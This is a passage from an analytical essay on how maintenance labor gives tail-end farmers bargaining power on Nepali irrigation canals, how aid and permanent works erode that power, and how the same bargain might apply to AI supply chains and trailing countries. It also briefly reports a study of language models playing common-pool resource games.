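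Kings took much less when the other players had contributed the money themselves. In this version, each player started with $10 and could contribute to a fund that tripled the money and divided it equally. The possible earnings were the same as with the common pool, and the first three players were about equally cooperative. Kings took an average of $0.63 from the fund. With the common pool, they took an average of $18.16 beyond the $30 that an ordinary player could take. After noticing this difference, the researchers doubled the number of groups with kings to make sure it wasn't due to a small sample.

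Cox and colleagues attribute the difference to reciprocity. A person who gives up his own money seems more generous than one who takes less than he could. Maintenance labor is like giving up money, since a tail-ender gives up days he could have spent on his own fields. Head-enders might therefore leave him some water in gratitude, even if they won't need his help again, so labor could protect tail-enders without giving them any leverage.

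The king games differ from the irrigation game in too many other ways to show how much the need for labor matters. They have only one round, four players instead of five, and no canal to maintain. A better test would use the irrigation game and change only how much water arrives without any investment. If upstream players took more when the canal needed less investment, that would be direct evidence that the need for labor gives downstream players leverage.

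### Language models as kings

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) adapted the common-pool games for eleven AI language models. Four copies of the same model played for up to 12 rounds. After each round, the money left in the pool doubled, up to $120, but if less than $12 was left, the pool was gone for good. Borah ran each game five times per model and recorded how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

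This survival rate was 34.5 percent lower with a boss and 72.7 percent lower with a king than in games where all four players had equal power. It was 87.3 percent lower when the king could also lie to the others about the size of the pool.

The pool refills by itself, so the king doesn't need anyone's labor. But even a selfish king should want to preserve the pool. If all four players take $15, the remaining $60 doubles, returning the pool to $120, and each player earns $20 a round, or $240 over the whole game. A king who takes the remaining $75 in the first round earns $25 and ends the game.

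Many of the models made this mistake. As king, GPT-4o-mini took an average of 96 percent of what the others had left, and the pool collapsed almost at once. The same model answered correctly every time Borah asked how much a player could take without depleting the pool, so it failed as king despite being able to do the arithmetic.

GPT-4o, by contrast, sustained the pool in all five games with a king. In the example Borah shows, the king took little until the final round and then took a large share. A king played by another model, o3, did the same in a game that lasted all 12 rounds. Olson's stationary bandit would also have a reason to wait until the end to take everything.

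These results show how particular models play under particular instructions, not how people would behave. Borah found that the models' kings differed substantially from human ones. GPT-4o came closest, while smaller models took three to four times as much. With a king, the survival rate ranged from zero to 100 percent across models, so a researcher using one model to stand in for people could have reached almost any conclusion.

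Even a model that matched the human results might do so for different reasons. It doesn't have to live on what it earns, and its training data probably included discussions of the tragedy of the commons. Four copies of one model also differ much less than four farmers do. The weaker players in the simulations had no labor to offer, so the results can't show whether withholding labor would restrain a king.

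Researchers can still use the simulations to design experiments with people. Cox and colleagues' human kings played only once, so they had no future income to protect. If people played Borah's 12-round game, researchers could test whether kings limit what they take until the last round. They could then make the pool's recovery depend on the other players' work and test whether kings leave more for those players.

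## How outside money and permanent works remove the need for labor

In the experiments, the researchers set how much work the canal needed. On a real canal, a government or a foreign donor can reduce that work by paying for a headworks that survives floods. Ostrom argued that many donor-funded improvements had backfired because their planners ignored the rules farmers had made for sharing water and work.

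### Ostrom's argument about aid

Ostrom treated these rules as a form of social capital. Like the physical capital of headworks and channels, they help a canal deliver water. But farmers on an unequal canal agreed to their rules under conditions that included the head-enders' need for help with maintenance. New works can remove those conditions, and the canal may then produce less than its planners expected.

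A concrete headworks brings in most of the water by itself, so one more day of maintenance adds little. Head-enders then lose little when a tail-ender stays home, so they have less reason to leave him water. Once he gets less water, he has less reason to work on the canal, and the lower channels, which head-enders never needed, fill with silt. A government crew that clears the upper canal every spring can start the same process.

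Tail-enders can lose their bargaining power without anyone intending it. The donor may want to help the poorest farmers, and the head-enders may be no greedier than before. Tail-enders may even welcome the new headworks because it spares them weeks of hard work, and not notice what they have lost until the next dry spring.

### The example with a permanent headworks

In the earlier two-farmer example, the canal's water was worth B + a(L_H + L_T). With the old stone-and-mud headworks, B was 0 and a was 10. Suppose a donor pays for a concrete headworks that delivers water worth 128 without any maintenance, while a falls to 6. If H and T still make an agreement, each works six days instead of ten, and the total is the same as before:

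128 + 6 × 12 = 200.

The value of T's water is 3a²/4, so it falls from 75 to 27. He saves 32 in labor but loses 48 in water, so his net gain falls from 25 to 9. H's net gain rises from 75 to 155.

Somebody also has to keep the agreement going by calling meetings, recording attendance and settling disputes. Suppose this costs H 10 a year. On the old canal the agreement was worth 25 to him, so he still gained 15. With the new headworks it is worth only 9. He would net 145 with the agreement and 146 without it, so he lets it lapse, and T gets nothing. T could save the agreement by paying part of the cost, since together they gain 18 from it, but H would have to trust T to pay.

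Without T's help, the canal carries water worth 164, less than it did with the old stone headworks. Someone who measured the flow might blame the contractor who built the concrete replacement. Even so, the two farmers together net 146, compared with 90 on the old canal after the cost of organizing. The donor has raised the village's income, but H has received the entire increase as well as T's former share.

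### When tail-enders gain anyway

Now suppose the headworks delivers all 200 by itself and never needs work, so B is 200 and a is 0. T has nothing to offer H, and H takes all 200.

But H may not be able to use that much. If his fields can use only 150 worth of water, the remaining 50 flows down to T. T gets less than the 75 he had on the old canal, but he no longer has to work for it, so he nets 50 instead of 25. The limit of 150 made no difference before, because H's share was only 125.

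| Canal | Total water | T's water | H's net | T's net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old headworks, with agreement | 200 | 75 | 75 | 25 |
| New headworks that needs some work, with agreement | 200 | 27 | 155 | 9 |
| New headworks that needs some work, no agreement | 164 | 0 | 146 | 0 |
| New headworks that needs no work, H can use everything | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| New headworks that needs no work, H can use only 150 | 200 | 50 | 150 | 50 |

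(The net figures leave out the cost of organizing.)

If the headworks needs no maintenance, T does better than before whenever water worth more than 25 flows past H's fields. Ostrom's argument therefore fails where new works bring in much more water than head-enders can use. It also fails where something other than leverage protects tail-enders, such as a dividing weir, an official who enforces the schedule, or head-enders who think they ought to share.

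The effect of a new headworks on tail-enders can depend on the season. On the Thulo Kulo, head-enders may have water to spare during the monsoon but not in April, so a new headworks could leave tail-enders with more water for their monsoon rice and less for their spring maize.

Dry-season water is a large part of what current programs promise. The Small Irrigation Programme's *Report on Short-Term Monitoring Survey* (2026) describes a plan by the governments of Nepal and Switzerland to provide year-round irrigation through 1,385 small systems in Koshi Province, each of which would serve about 49 households and 15 hectares on average. Tail-enders on these canals will probably have enough water in the monsoon, so the dry months will best show how farmers share it.

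### Linings, paid crews and grants

Unlike a headworks, a lining stops water from soaking away before it reaches the fields, so each day of work at the intake can bring more water to the crops. If the lining raised a from 10 to 12, T's net gain would rise from 25 to 36. A lined canal also needs fewer repairs, which reduces T's leverage, but the extra water may outweigh that loss. This would fit the good performance of lined canals in the Nepali data.

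A paid crew can weaken T's position as much as concrete does. In the earlier landslide example, the canal needed 20 days of work, and T netted 50 by sharing the job with H. If the irrigation department sends a crew to do 15 of those days, H can finish alone at a cost of 12.5. T's help would save only 6.25, and T would net about 3.

A paid crew can replace farmers' labor only while its budget lasts, unlike a concrete headworks. When the money runs out, head-enders need their neighbors' labor again, but by then the farmers may have stopped recording attendance and fining absentees. *Intervention Processes and Irrigation Institutions*, a Wageningen thesis on farmer-managed canals in Nepal, describes farmers who had maintained their systems unaided but depended on outside resources after a project intervened. The rules they used in practice also weakened.

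T can lose leverage even if the crew never comes. Suppose H believes there is an even chance that the department will clear the landslide for free, and he can wait to find out without losing his crop. If it does, he gets all the water, worth 200. If it doesn't, he can clear the canal alone and net nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 100 to him on average, as much as he and T could net together by doing the work themselves. Working together would leave no extra gain to split, so T can't bargain for any water. Even a one-in-four chance of a free crew would cut T's net from 50 to 25.

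Cash grants to individual farmers don't change B or a until somebody spends the money on the canal. A grant might help T by letting him hold out longer in a standoff, but T would be worse off if H spent his own grant on hired workers.

### Labor as a claim to water

Farmers' labor can also give them a right to water that lasts longer than one season's bargain. Nepal's legal code of 1853 gave first use of a canal's water to whoever had built it at his own expense or with his own physical labor (von Benda-Beckmann, Spiertz and von Benda-Beckmann, *Disputing Water Rights*, 1997). The code also gave priority to the field closest to the source, so it protected head-enders as well as builders. At Chherlung, farmers received water shares in return for the money and labor they contributed, according to IFPRI.

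This kind of claim is harder to defend when the state pays for the works. Under a 1967 law, the state became the owner of any irrigation system it had rehabilitated or expanded. Pradhan and Belbase write in *Institutional Reforms in Irrigation Sector for Sustainable Agriculture Water Management* that the government at one time put even farmer-managed systems under agency management after rehabilitating them. Tail-end farmers whose grandfathers had helped dig the canal might then have to ask an official for water.

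But some farmers benefit when the old rules are lost. Von Benda-Beckmann and colleagues note that projects required a new association of everyone whose land the canal could reach, without considering how this would affect earlier users. People who expected to get water for the first time supported the projects, while those who already had full rights tended to object. The members of the Raj Kulo kept out people who hadn't invested in the canal, which would be harder to justify if the government had paid for it.

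### Rajapur before and after

Rajapur is an island in western Nepal, where the Karnali river spreads onto the plains. Its main canal, the Budhi Kulo, grew to serve more than 10,000 hectares. As Gill describes in *The water bringers* (2016), up to 5,000 men used to gather at the intake every autumn and spend weeks or months digging out stones and sand by hand. A surveyor assigned each village a stretch to clear. Village leaders called barghars rounded up the workers and helped settle disputes during the week or two around rice seeding when farmers had to ration water.

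In 1991 the Asian Development Bank approved a $16.6 million loan to rehabilitate the island's canals. Engineers wanted to join five smaller canals to the Budhi Kulo, but local leaders convinced them that this would mean overhauling the way farmers ran their systems. The project joined only two. It also replaced some of the brushwood dams that farmers had put up each April to send water into the branches with concrete weirs.

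The concrete weirs saved the farmers from rebuilding the dams but left them with much more sand and silt to remove each year. When a flood washed away a brushwood dam, the water also swept sediment out of the canal, but the new weirs had no way to release it. The farmers switched to excavators, and a single machine can clear the intake in weeks or even days. Barghars now collect a few hundred rupees a year per bigha (about two-thirds of a hectare) for fuel and a driver.

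The Budhi Kulo therefore still needs a great deal of maintenance, but it no longer needs thousands of workers. A tail-end village can refuse to pay its fee, but this is a weaker threat than refusing to work. If half the farmers on a canal refused to pay, the other half's bills would double, but in the earlier example of six farmers sharing a repair, the burden on those who came to work quadrupled when half stayed home. Tail-enders at Rajapur might regain some leverage when the excavators break down, since Gill reports that workers are then hard to find.

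Thapa, whose organization began documenting the project in 1995, describes a different kind of harm in *Farmer Participation in Rajapur Irrigation Rehabilitation Project*. The project relied on a new Central Farmers Committee instead of strengthening the farmers' old organization. The committee was active during planning but went several years without meeting after construction began. Farmers had usually settled irrigation disputes among themselves, but now they took most of them, including several over how to share water, to the project office. A conflict between Bhimapur and Muraiya ended up with the district administration and the police.

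Downstream farmers' loss of leverage doesn't explain these disputes very well. Thapa blames the new committee, which pushed aside capable leaders but didn't do the job they had done. A project could make or avoid that mistake whether or not it removed the need for labor.

Gill is more positive about the farmers' organizations. He says the new branch committees were mostly the old organizations under a new name, with the old leaders as presidents and members. In 2015 he found barghars still helping to run the canals, and one village had just elected its barghars by ballot for the first time. GlobalDev reports that such leaders also remain central to canal management on two other modernized systems in western Nepal. Thapa wrote about the construction years, so the farmers at Rajapur may have recovered later.

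Neither Gill nor Thapa compares how much water reached the tail before and after the project. A civil war, the end of bonded labor and the departure of many young men also changed the island during those years. Rajapur is good evidence that machines can replace mass labor on a canal, but weak evidence about how farmers share water afterward.

### The case for outside help

The old system at Rajapur was often brutal. The head of one branch canal told Gill that about three-quarters of the workers at the intake had been kamaiyas, bonded laborers who worked for wealthier households. Many were trapped by debts that lasted for generations. Leaders could order them into the river in December, and anyone who disobeyed risked a fine or physical punishment. The kamaiyas gained their freedom in 2000.

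Their work gave the kamaiyas no leverage over water. Only their landlords could threaten to withhold that labor, and any water won that way would have gone to the landlords' fields. A worker has leverage only if he is free to refuse and has something to gain from the bargain. Dipak Gyawali, a former water minister, told Gill that the system was "hydraulic despotism" but that nobody could run such a canal without it. If he is right, keeping the Rajapur canals dependent on labor would also have kept a reason to force people to work.

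Free farmers also have to do a lot of work for their leverage. On the old canal in the example, T bears a labor cost of 50 for a net gain of 25. Nepal's Department of Water Resources and Irrigation says farmers in Dang district face "terrible hardship" after floods and landslides damage their diversions, and that maintaining these systems is beyond the farmers' technical and other resources. The department builds permanent works, so it has an interest in making the old ones sound bad, but canals that take thousands of days of work a year are plainly a burden.

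Bhujel, a farmer on the Hadiya canal, told Spotlight Nepal (2019) that farmers used to go to the intake almost every day during the monsoon to protect it from floods. After a project built permanent works and lined the canal, she had uninterrupted water for her rice, and her harvest reportedly rose from 125 quintals to 180. The size of the increase is doubtful because both figures are impossibly high for her plot of about a sixth of a hectare, but her account of the work she was spared is easier to believe.

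Farmers without a working bargain may build nothing without outside help. *The Value of Decentralized Decision-Making* (Giné, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) reports preliminary results from a randomized trial in 240 villages in Telangana, India, where small reservoirs feed the fields through earthen channels. In 192 villages, the researchers organized construction of a new channel. In the other 48, they divided the same amount of money among the farmers to spend as they liked. All 192 villages got a channel, but few of the 48 built one. The researchers put the number at six in one place and about 20 percent in another.

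The new channels gave farmers about 40 more days of irrigation. They also cut labor costs by about 10 percent, because farmers could control weeds by flooding their fields. But wages fell for the women who did most of the weeding, so the project may have left families that depended on those wages worse off.

Tail-enders in these villages were unlikely to solve the problem themselves. Anyone who paid for a channel to his own plot had to run it past the upstream fields, where he couldn't stop other farmers from taking the water. About 45 percent of the existing channels were in disrepair and out of use. Ostrom's warning about damaging farmers' rules applies much less to a village where farmers rarely meet and have no consistent rules for sharing water.

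### Help that leaves work for the farmers

A project begun in 1985 in Nepal's Indrawati basin tried to improve 19 canals without taking control of them away from the farmers. The International Water Management Institute (IWMI), which then had a different name, ran the project with a Nepali government secretariat and a Ford Foundation grant. The staff had concluded that farmers' rules evolved as they planned and built their canals, so the project involved the farmers from construction onward and let them decide how to operate the canals. The farmers also had to supply labor and cover part of the cost.

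Lam and Ostrom followed the 19 canals for more than a decade and published their results in *Analyzing the Dynamic Complexity of Development Interventions* (2010). The canals generally improved soon after construction, but many didn't keep their gains. Canals tended to do well in the long run when farmers enforced rules, had effective leaders and kept doing the maintenance together.

That fits the view that concrete structures can't replace farmers' organization. But 19 canals are very few for separating the effects of rules, leaders and labor, and farmers who receive enough water may find all three easier to keep up. The project also had no comparison group of similar canals that received ordinary aid, so we can't tell how much the farmers' contributions helped.

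Donors can also pay for organizing farmers instead of building permanent works. Sirsia-Dudhaura is a 1950s government canal in Nepal's southern plains. By the 1980s, farmers were breaching its banks to take water and had no part in running it. In April 1987, a project sent field workers to live among them and help them form 15 local groups and a canal-wide association. The groups cleaned field channels and parts of the branch canals. Gautam reports in *Role of Social Organizers in Improving Irrigation Management* that tail-enders on the Dudhaura side then got water earlier and more reliably, while farmers at the head finished irrigating sooner.

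Gautam worked for the project, and he doesn't support these claims with flow measurements. Clean channels carry more water to the tail whether or not head-enders become more willing to share, so the improvement may have had little to do with bargaining. Gautam usefully warns against giving farmers construction contracts while they are still getting organized, because they can pick up the government's preference for building things over running them.

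### Agreeing on shares before construction

A donor can preserve tail-enders' leverage by matching the farmers' labor. Suppose the donor supplies wire, tools or a machine only on days when farmers come to work, so that each day of their labor brings in water worth 12 instead of 10. Total water rises from 200 to 288, T's net gain from 25 to 36, and H's from 75 to 108. Matched labor benefits both farmers because it raises a, whereas a finished headworks raises B, and H captures that whole increase if he can use the water.

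The drawback is that H and T now work 12 days each instead of 10. Matching protects T by keeping the canal dependent on hard work. But he would rather get water worth 50 from a headworks that needs no work.

Many projects require labor only during construction. The World Bank-funded program in Nepal, for example, asked farmers to promise labor worth 20 percent of the estimated cost. This requirement gives tail-enders leverage only until the works are finished. The work can also fall on the wrong people. At Rajapur, local residents had to contribute labor for new roads, and kamaiyas did much of it on their landlords' behalf. In the Telangana trial, whether villagers or contractors built the channel made no real difference to the division of water, at least over the next three growing seasons.

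Tail-enders can still use their temporary leverage to get a permanent share. Suppose the donor will build a headworks that needs no maintenance, but only if both farmers agree. If T refuses, they keep the old canal, where H nets 75 and T nets 25. The new headworks would give them 200 to divide, 100 more than they net now. If they split that gain equally, H gets 125 and T gets 75. Each then has as much water as he had on the old canal, without doing any maintenance. If the donor didn't require T's consent, H could take all 200, so H has a good reason to apply for the headworks without telling T.

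After construction, T has no labor to withhold, and H loses nothing in later years by breaking his promise, however patient he is. The farmers therefore have to fix the division of water before T consents, perhaps with a weir that sends three-eighths of the flow to T's fields. On the old canal, such a weir would have discouraged both farmers from working, but this doesn't matter when the headworks needs no maintenance.

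Chherlung has weirs of this kind, which divide the water according to the farmers' shares. IFPRI reports that later rehabilitation replaced many of the wooden ones with cement. A cement weir can protect tail-enders for decades if the builders copy the farmers' proportions exactly, but any error in the proportions will last just as long.

A donor also has to decide whose consent to ask for. In half of the Telangana villages that received a channel, farmers voted on where to put it. In the other half, the researchers chose the location worth the most to the farmers as a whole, based on what each had privately said he would pay. Giné and colleagues found that the villages that voted got about ten fewer days of irrigation, and that voting shifted water toward farmers near the reservoir and those with large plots. These farmers were more likely to turn out and to get the channel they wanted. A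 donor who wants to protect tail-enders should therefore ask for their consent separately instead of relying on a vote. Requiring their consent would let them block works that most of the village needs, so the donor might also have to limit how long they can withhold it.

Even a fair agreement may not last. Von Benda-Beckmann and colleagues found that farmers in Nepal repeatedly renegotiate their water rights and labor duties as landslides move the canals, newcomers arrive and people plant different crops. On the old canals, tail-enders could threaten to withhold labor in each renegotiation. Once a permanent headworks has made their labor unnecessary, they need a court or an official willing to enforce their share.

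## What trailing AI developers and countries supply to the leaders

The most capable AI models depend on machines, chips, minerals and people that often come from countries without such models. These countries may therefore have some of the bargaining power that maintenance labor gives farmers at the tail of a canal.

Ostrom and Gardner wrote about irrigation, and apparently nobody has applied their bargain of labor for water to AI, so the comparison made here is untested. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies Ostrom's principles for lasting self-government to shared datasets, models and computing, but it doesn't discuss the bargain. Orange Pill Wiki's *Power Asymmetries in the Commons* likens AI companies' power to government agencies' former power over irrigation communities, and it leaves out the bargain too.

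In this comparison, the water stands for the benefits of advanced AI, such as access to the best models, the computing power to run them and the income they earn. The leaders get these benefits first. Maintenance labor stands for whatever the leaders need from others to keep producing those benefits.

### Who leads and who follows

AI leaders are the developers of the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and the states that host them. Followers are the developers and states that trail them, including China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral. By this definition, the United States is the only leading state in late 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability, finds that American developers have made every frontier model since 2023. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul 2026) counts three American companies at the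 frontier and dozens of strong competitors in China.

Estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI differ. Epoch AI puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. An American government center put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and said the gap was widening, but independent measurements show a fairly constant gap, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese models matched American ones released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months.

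Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts the gap between the two countries' top models at 2.7 percent (Caixin Global, 2026). That doesn't necessarily contradict the other estimates, because a small difference in scores can take months to close.

China is also a very unusual follower. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) groups it with the United States as an "AI superpower" able to build almost everything itself. It calls Britain, France and South Korea "middle powers", which are strong in research but can't build the most advanced models without outside help. In canal terms, China is a downstream farmer with a fairly good well, while most other countries have a poor well or none.

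### Machines, chips and memory

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration in each part of the AI supply chain by squaring each supplier's percentage share and adding the results. A single supplier scores 10,000, and American regulators call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Use of frontier models scores about 1,150, while several inputs score above 8,000. The leaders compete with one another but buy from suppliers with few or no competitors.

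The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on silicon wafers. It makes about 70 a year, according to Dylan in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a study of Dutch bargaining power by a former policy lead at Britain's AI Security Institute. If exports stopped, chip factories could still use the machines they have, but nobody could equip a new factory for the most advanced chips. The existing machines would probably also produce less over time, because ASML's engineers work alongside them and have skills that can be learned only from experience.

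ASML needs suppliers too. Its California subsidiary, Cymer, builds the light source for its machines with the German laser maker Trumpf, and Germany's Zeiss is the only maker of the mirrors. So although the Dutch government can stop exports on its own, it can't keep production going without American and German parts.

Taiwan's TSMC does about 90 percent of the advanced packaging that joins processors and memory into a working AI chip. Akimitsu also puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced processor manufacturing at 92 percent, but that figure comes from a 2021 source and may be out of date. If Taiwan stopped deliveries, data centers would keep running on the chips they have, but the leaders soon could not expand. The computing used to train AI models has doubled about every six months over the deep-learning era, so a developer stuck at its current level for a year would have a quarter of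 what that trend requires.

South Korea's main contribution is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make all of it. The largest, SK Hynix, has about 57 percent of the market. Since the market scores 4,174 on Akimitsu's index, the other two must have roughly a fifth each:

57² + 22² + 21² = 4,174.

If Samsung alone withheld memory, its two competitors would want the orders but might not have the factories to fill them. If both Korean companies withheld it, supply would fall by nearly four-fifths.

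### Minerals that cost little

China's strongest position is in minerals. In 2024 it mined 60 percent of the rare earths used in magnets, refined 91 percent of them and made 94 percent of the world's sintered permanent magnets, according to the International Energy Agency commentary *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. These magnets are used in cars, wind turbines, weapons and data center equipment. China also produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors.

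These materials can be hard to do without even though the leaders spend very little on them. Akimitsu uses the standard result that if an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a small percentage rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ times that percentage. Suppose gallium makes up 0.1 percent of a component's cost. If the price of gallium rises tenfold, the component costs only 0.9 percent more. But without any gallium, the manufacturer can't make the component.

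This resembles the landslide in the earlier canal example, where the canal carried no water until somebody finished the whole repair. China can also withhold minerals without persuading many separate companies, because exporters need a state license. Buyers need minerals repeatedly, but those with large stockpiles can wait.

### Electricity, researchers and customers

The leaders get most of their electricity at home. Data centers used 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023, and projections for 2028 range from 6.7 to 12 percent. A new power plant typically waits about five years to connect to the grid, so a town or utility that refuses a data center can cause a serious delay, but the developer can look for another town. Governments abroad also compete to be hosts. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes European states arguing over which of them will get new computing centers.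 Such competing hosts are like the two tail-enders who bid against each other for one place at the intake.

Researchers are harder to replace, and many come from China, the country the United States most wants to stay ahead of. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* cites an estimate that China has about half of the world's AI developers. A researcher who moves to California can bargain over his salary and may be able to influence his employer, but his home country gains no leverage from his work unless it can call him back. If many researchers left at once, the leaders' projects would slow down, but each researcher would give up a good salary by leaving.

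Customers supply income every month, and they can often switch. On OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many companies' models, Chinese models accounted for about 66 percent of activity in July 2026 and American ones for 33 percent. One platform isn't representative of the whole market, but it shows that many users can manage without the leaders' models. Losing any one customer does a leader very little harm, and leaders can also cover their expenses with investors' money for a while. Private investment in American AI was nearly $286 billion in 2025.

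Governments can combine customers' bargaining power through regulation or public purchasing. Brookings notes that access to the European market has already changed how large American technology companies behave. It also considers data from Japanese factories valuable for training robots. Once a company has copied old data, the data's owner can no longer withhold it. A factory that produces new data every day has more lasting leverage, especially if developers can train on the data only inside the plant.

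### Restraint and safety

Countries or their chip companies supply most of these inputs, such as gallium and lithography machines, so trailing AI developers such as DeepSeek and Mistral have much less to withhold. They can instead offer the leaders cooperation on safety by reporting dangerous incidents, letting outsiders check what they are doing, and not racing to catch up.

Trailing AI developers and countries can supply restraint, by not racing to overtake the leader. Like maintenance labor on a difficult canal, restraint is needed month after month, and the leader can't supply it on others' behalf. If the followers withdrew it, no data center would shut down, and a leader who wanted to go as fast as possible would hardly notice. But a leader who wanted to slow down would have to worry about being overtaken. A follower who threatens to race would also expose itself to the dangers of racing,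 and one that is already going as fast as it can has no restraint to withdraw.

Dozens of companies would struggle to coordinate restraint, so proposals usually rely on states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests monitoring AI chips from the fewer than 20 factories that can make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also proposes monitoring memory and packaging, and suggests that members could stop countries outside the agreement from renting AI chips or using members' models. Trailing countries would then accept restraint in return for access to chips and models, which is the closest these proposals come to the farmers' exchange of labor for water.

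Like the farmers' promises, such an agreement can be broken after one side has benefited from it. The proposal warns that a country could join, build up its own chip industry and then withdraw. On the canal, only the head-ender could take the other's work and then break his promise, but here the follower could also benefit and then back out.

| What leaders need | What would suffer first if others withheld it | Does the need recur? | Could the suppliers act together? |
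|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | New chip factories | Yes, for expansion and servicing | ASML is alone, but needs American and German parts |
| Advanced chips | Growth in computing power | Yes | Mostly one company |
| Memory | Production of new AI chips | Yes | Two Korean companies would have to agree |
| Rare earths and gallium | Factories without stocks | Yes | Yes, through Chinese export licenses |
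| Electricity and sites | New data centers | Power constantly, sites for expansion | Hard, because hosts compete |
| Researchers | Research projects | Yes | Hard, because each has his own job to lose |
| Customers and data | Income and new training data | Yes, except for data already copied | Mainly through governments and large buyers |
| Cooperation on safety | Leaders' ability to slow down safely | Yes | Only with many developers or their states |

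Suppliers of chip-making inputs don't have to act together to stop production. On a canal, one farmer's day of work can replace another's, so a single absence does little harm, but a chip maker needs both Korean memory and Dutch lithography machines and can't substitute one for the other. Chatham House, the British policy institute, therefore suggests that middle powers specialize in one part of the supply chain until others can't do without them. Support from other countries would mainly help such a supplier withstand the leader's response.

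### What China's mineral controls obtained

China has tested its leverage several times. It began requiring licenses to export gallium and germanium in 2023 and banned their export to the United States in December 2024. Many observers saw the ban as retaliation for American restrictions on chip technology, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Gallium prices outside China rose sharply. But nearly a year later, the United States was still refusing to sell China its best AI chips.

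The next attempt did far more damage. On April 4, 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs, China restricted exports of seven rare earths and magnets containing them. The IEA's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025) reports that exports fell sharply in April and May and that some carmakers cut production or temporarily closed factories. China eventually granted licenses, and exports recovered, but European prices for some rare earths reached six times those in China.

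Then on October 9 China added five more elements and a much broader rule. From December, companies anywhere in the world would need a Chinese license to trade certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software. He and President Xi met in South Korea at the end of the month and made a deal.

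According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China agreed to suspend the October controls, issue general licenses for rare earths and gallium, buy American soybeans and act against the trade in fentanyl ingredients. The United States agreed to cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points and keep other tariff increases suspended. It also suspended port and shipping measures and its "affiliates rule" for one year.

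The concession most closely connected with technology concerns the affiliates rule, which had extended American export restrictions from blacklisted companies to any company they mostly owned. The rule took effect on September 29, 2025, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains, and China announced its new mineral controls ten days later. The tariff cut is harder to attribute to minerals, because the United States had imposed those tariffs over fentanyl and China made promises about fentanyl in the same deal.

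China's mineral controls probably got the United States to suspend a restriction that was only six weeks old. That is real leverage, but the suspension mostly restored China's earlier position. China didn't get Nvidia's Blackwell chips, then the company's latest. We can't tell how hard it tried to get them, because Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing had banned China's biggest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips.

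AI developers also had little to do with the pressure that brought the two sides together. The IEA estimates that full rare-earth controls would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, including more than $3 trillion in the car industry. China could put pressure on the country that leads in AI because that country also needs cars, aircraft and weapons. Likewise, a head-ender with several other businesses would risk more than his rice in a quarrel.

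The two governments also disagreed about how much China had given up. The White House said the general licenses in effect removed every control China had imposed since 2023. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA a year later that general licensing requirements and the ban on exports to American military users remained.

When the one-year suspensions ran out, China extended them by only about two months. The pause in its October 2025 rare-earth controls now runs until January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, and the pause in its ban on gallium and germanium exports to the United States runs until January 27. Washington has announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods. Short extensions work like the installments of labor and water in the earlier example, since neither side can gain much by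 cheating before the other responds. They also leave both threats in place and give both sides more time to look for other suppliers.

### Why ASML gave the Dutch little leverage

The Netherlands seems to be in a stronger position than China because it is home to the only maker of an essential machine. Dylan tested this by interviewing former senior American and Dutch officials about negotiations between 2022 and 2024. The United States wanted the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling China its deep ultraviolet immersion machines, which are less advanced than EUV machines but can make fairly advanced chips.

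Some of these events suggest that the Netherlands had leverage. The United States restricted its own companies' sales first, in October 2022, and an American official publicly called this a "down payment". The two governments reached a deal in January 2023, but the Netherlands didn't impose controls until June and then let ASML keep shipping under licenses for several more months. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023.

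In the interviews, however, officials said the two governments had agreed on the timetable in advance, and the Netherlands revoked licenses soon after the Americans found out how many machines ASML was shipping. The United States could also have imposed its own controls on Dutch machines at any time, using a rule that covers foreign products made with American technology. Former American officials gave several reasons for waiting, mainly that they valued the alliance, but none mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

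A threat can work without anyone carrying it out, just as tail-enders with a lot of leverage may never have to withhold their labor. If American officials had held back because they feared losing access to ASML, the interviews should have revealed it. The interviews cover only one negotiation, and former officials may prefer to remember themselves as generous rather than afraid, but the interviews are still better evidence than ASML's market share.

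Bond University, in Australia, argues that the Netherlands, not the United States, controls the most important source of leverage in the contest over chips. It also says the Dutch have lost billions of dollars in sales to China by siding with the United States. A country with that much leverage would normally want something in return for such a loss.

Dylan concludes that a middle power must control something the leader can't easily replace, that cutting off the supply must hurt the leader more than the middle power, and that the middle power must be able to survive the leader's response. The Netherlands met the first condition, but carrying out its threat would have destroyed much of ASML's business, and the United States could have retaliated through parts, software, finance or military protection. China met all three for long enough to get a deal.

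South Korea seems to use its position more quietly. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes it as using its place in AI supply chains to bargain with the United States for security commitments and access to advanced technology. South Korea gives up some independence by siding with Washington, so this bargain is closer to the farmers' trade than to a strike.

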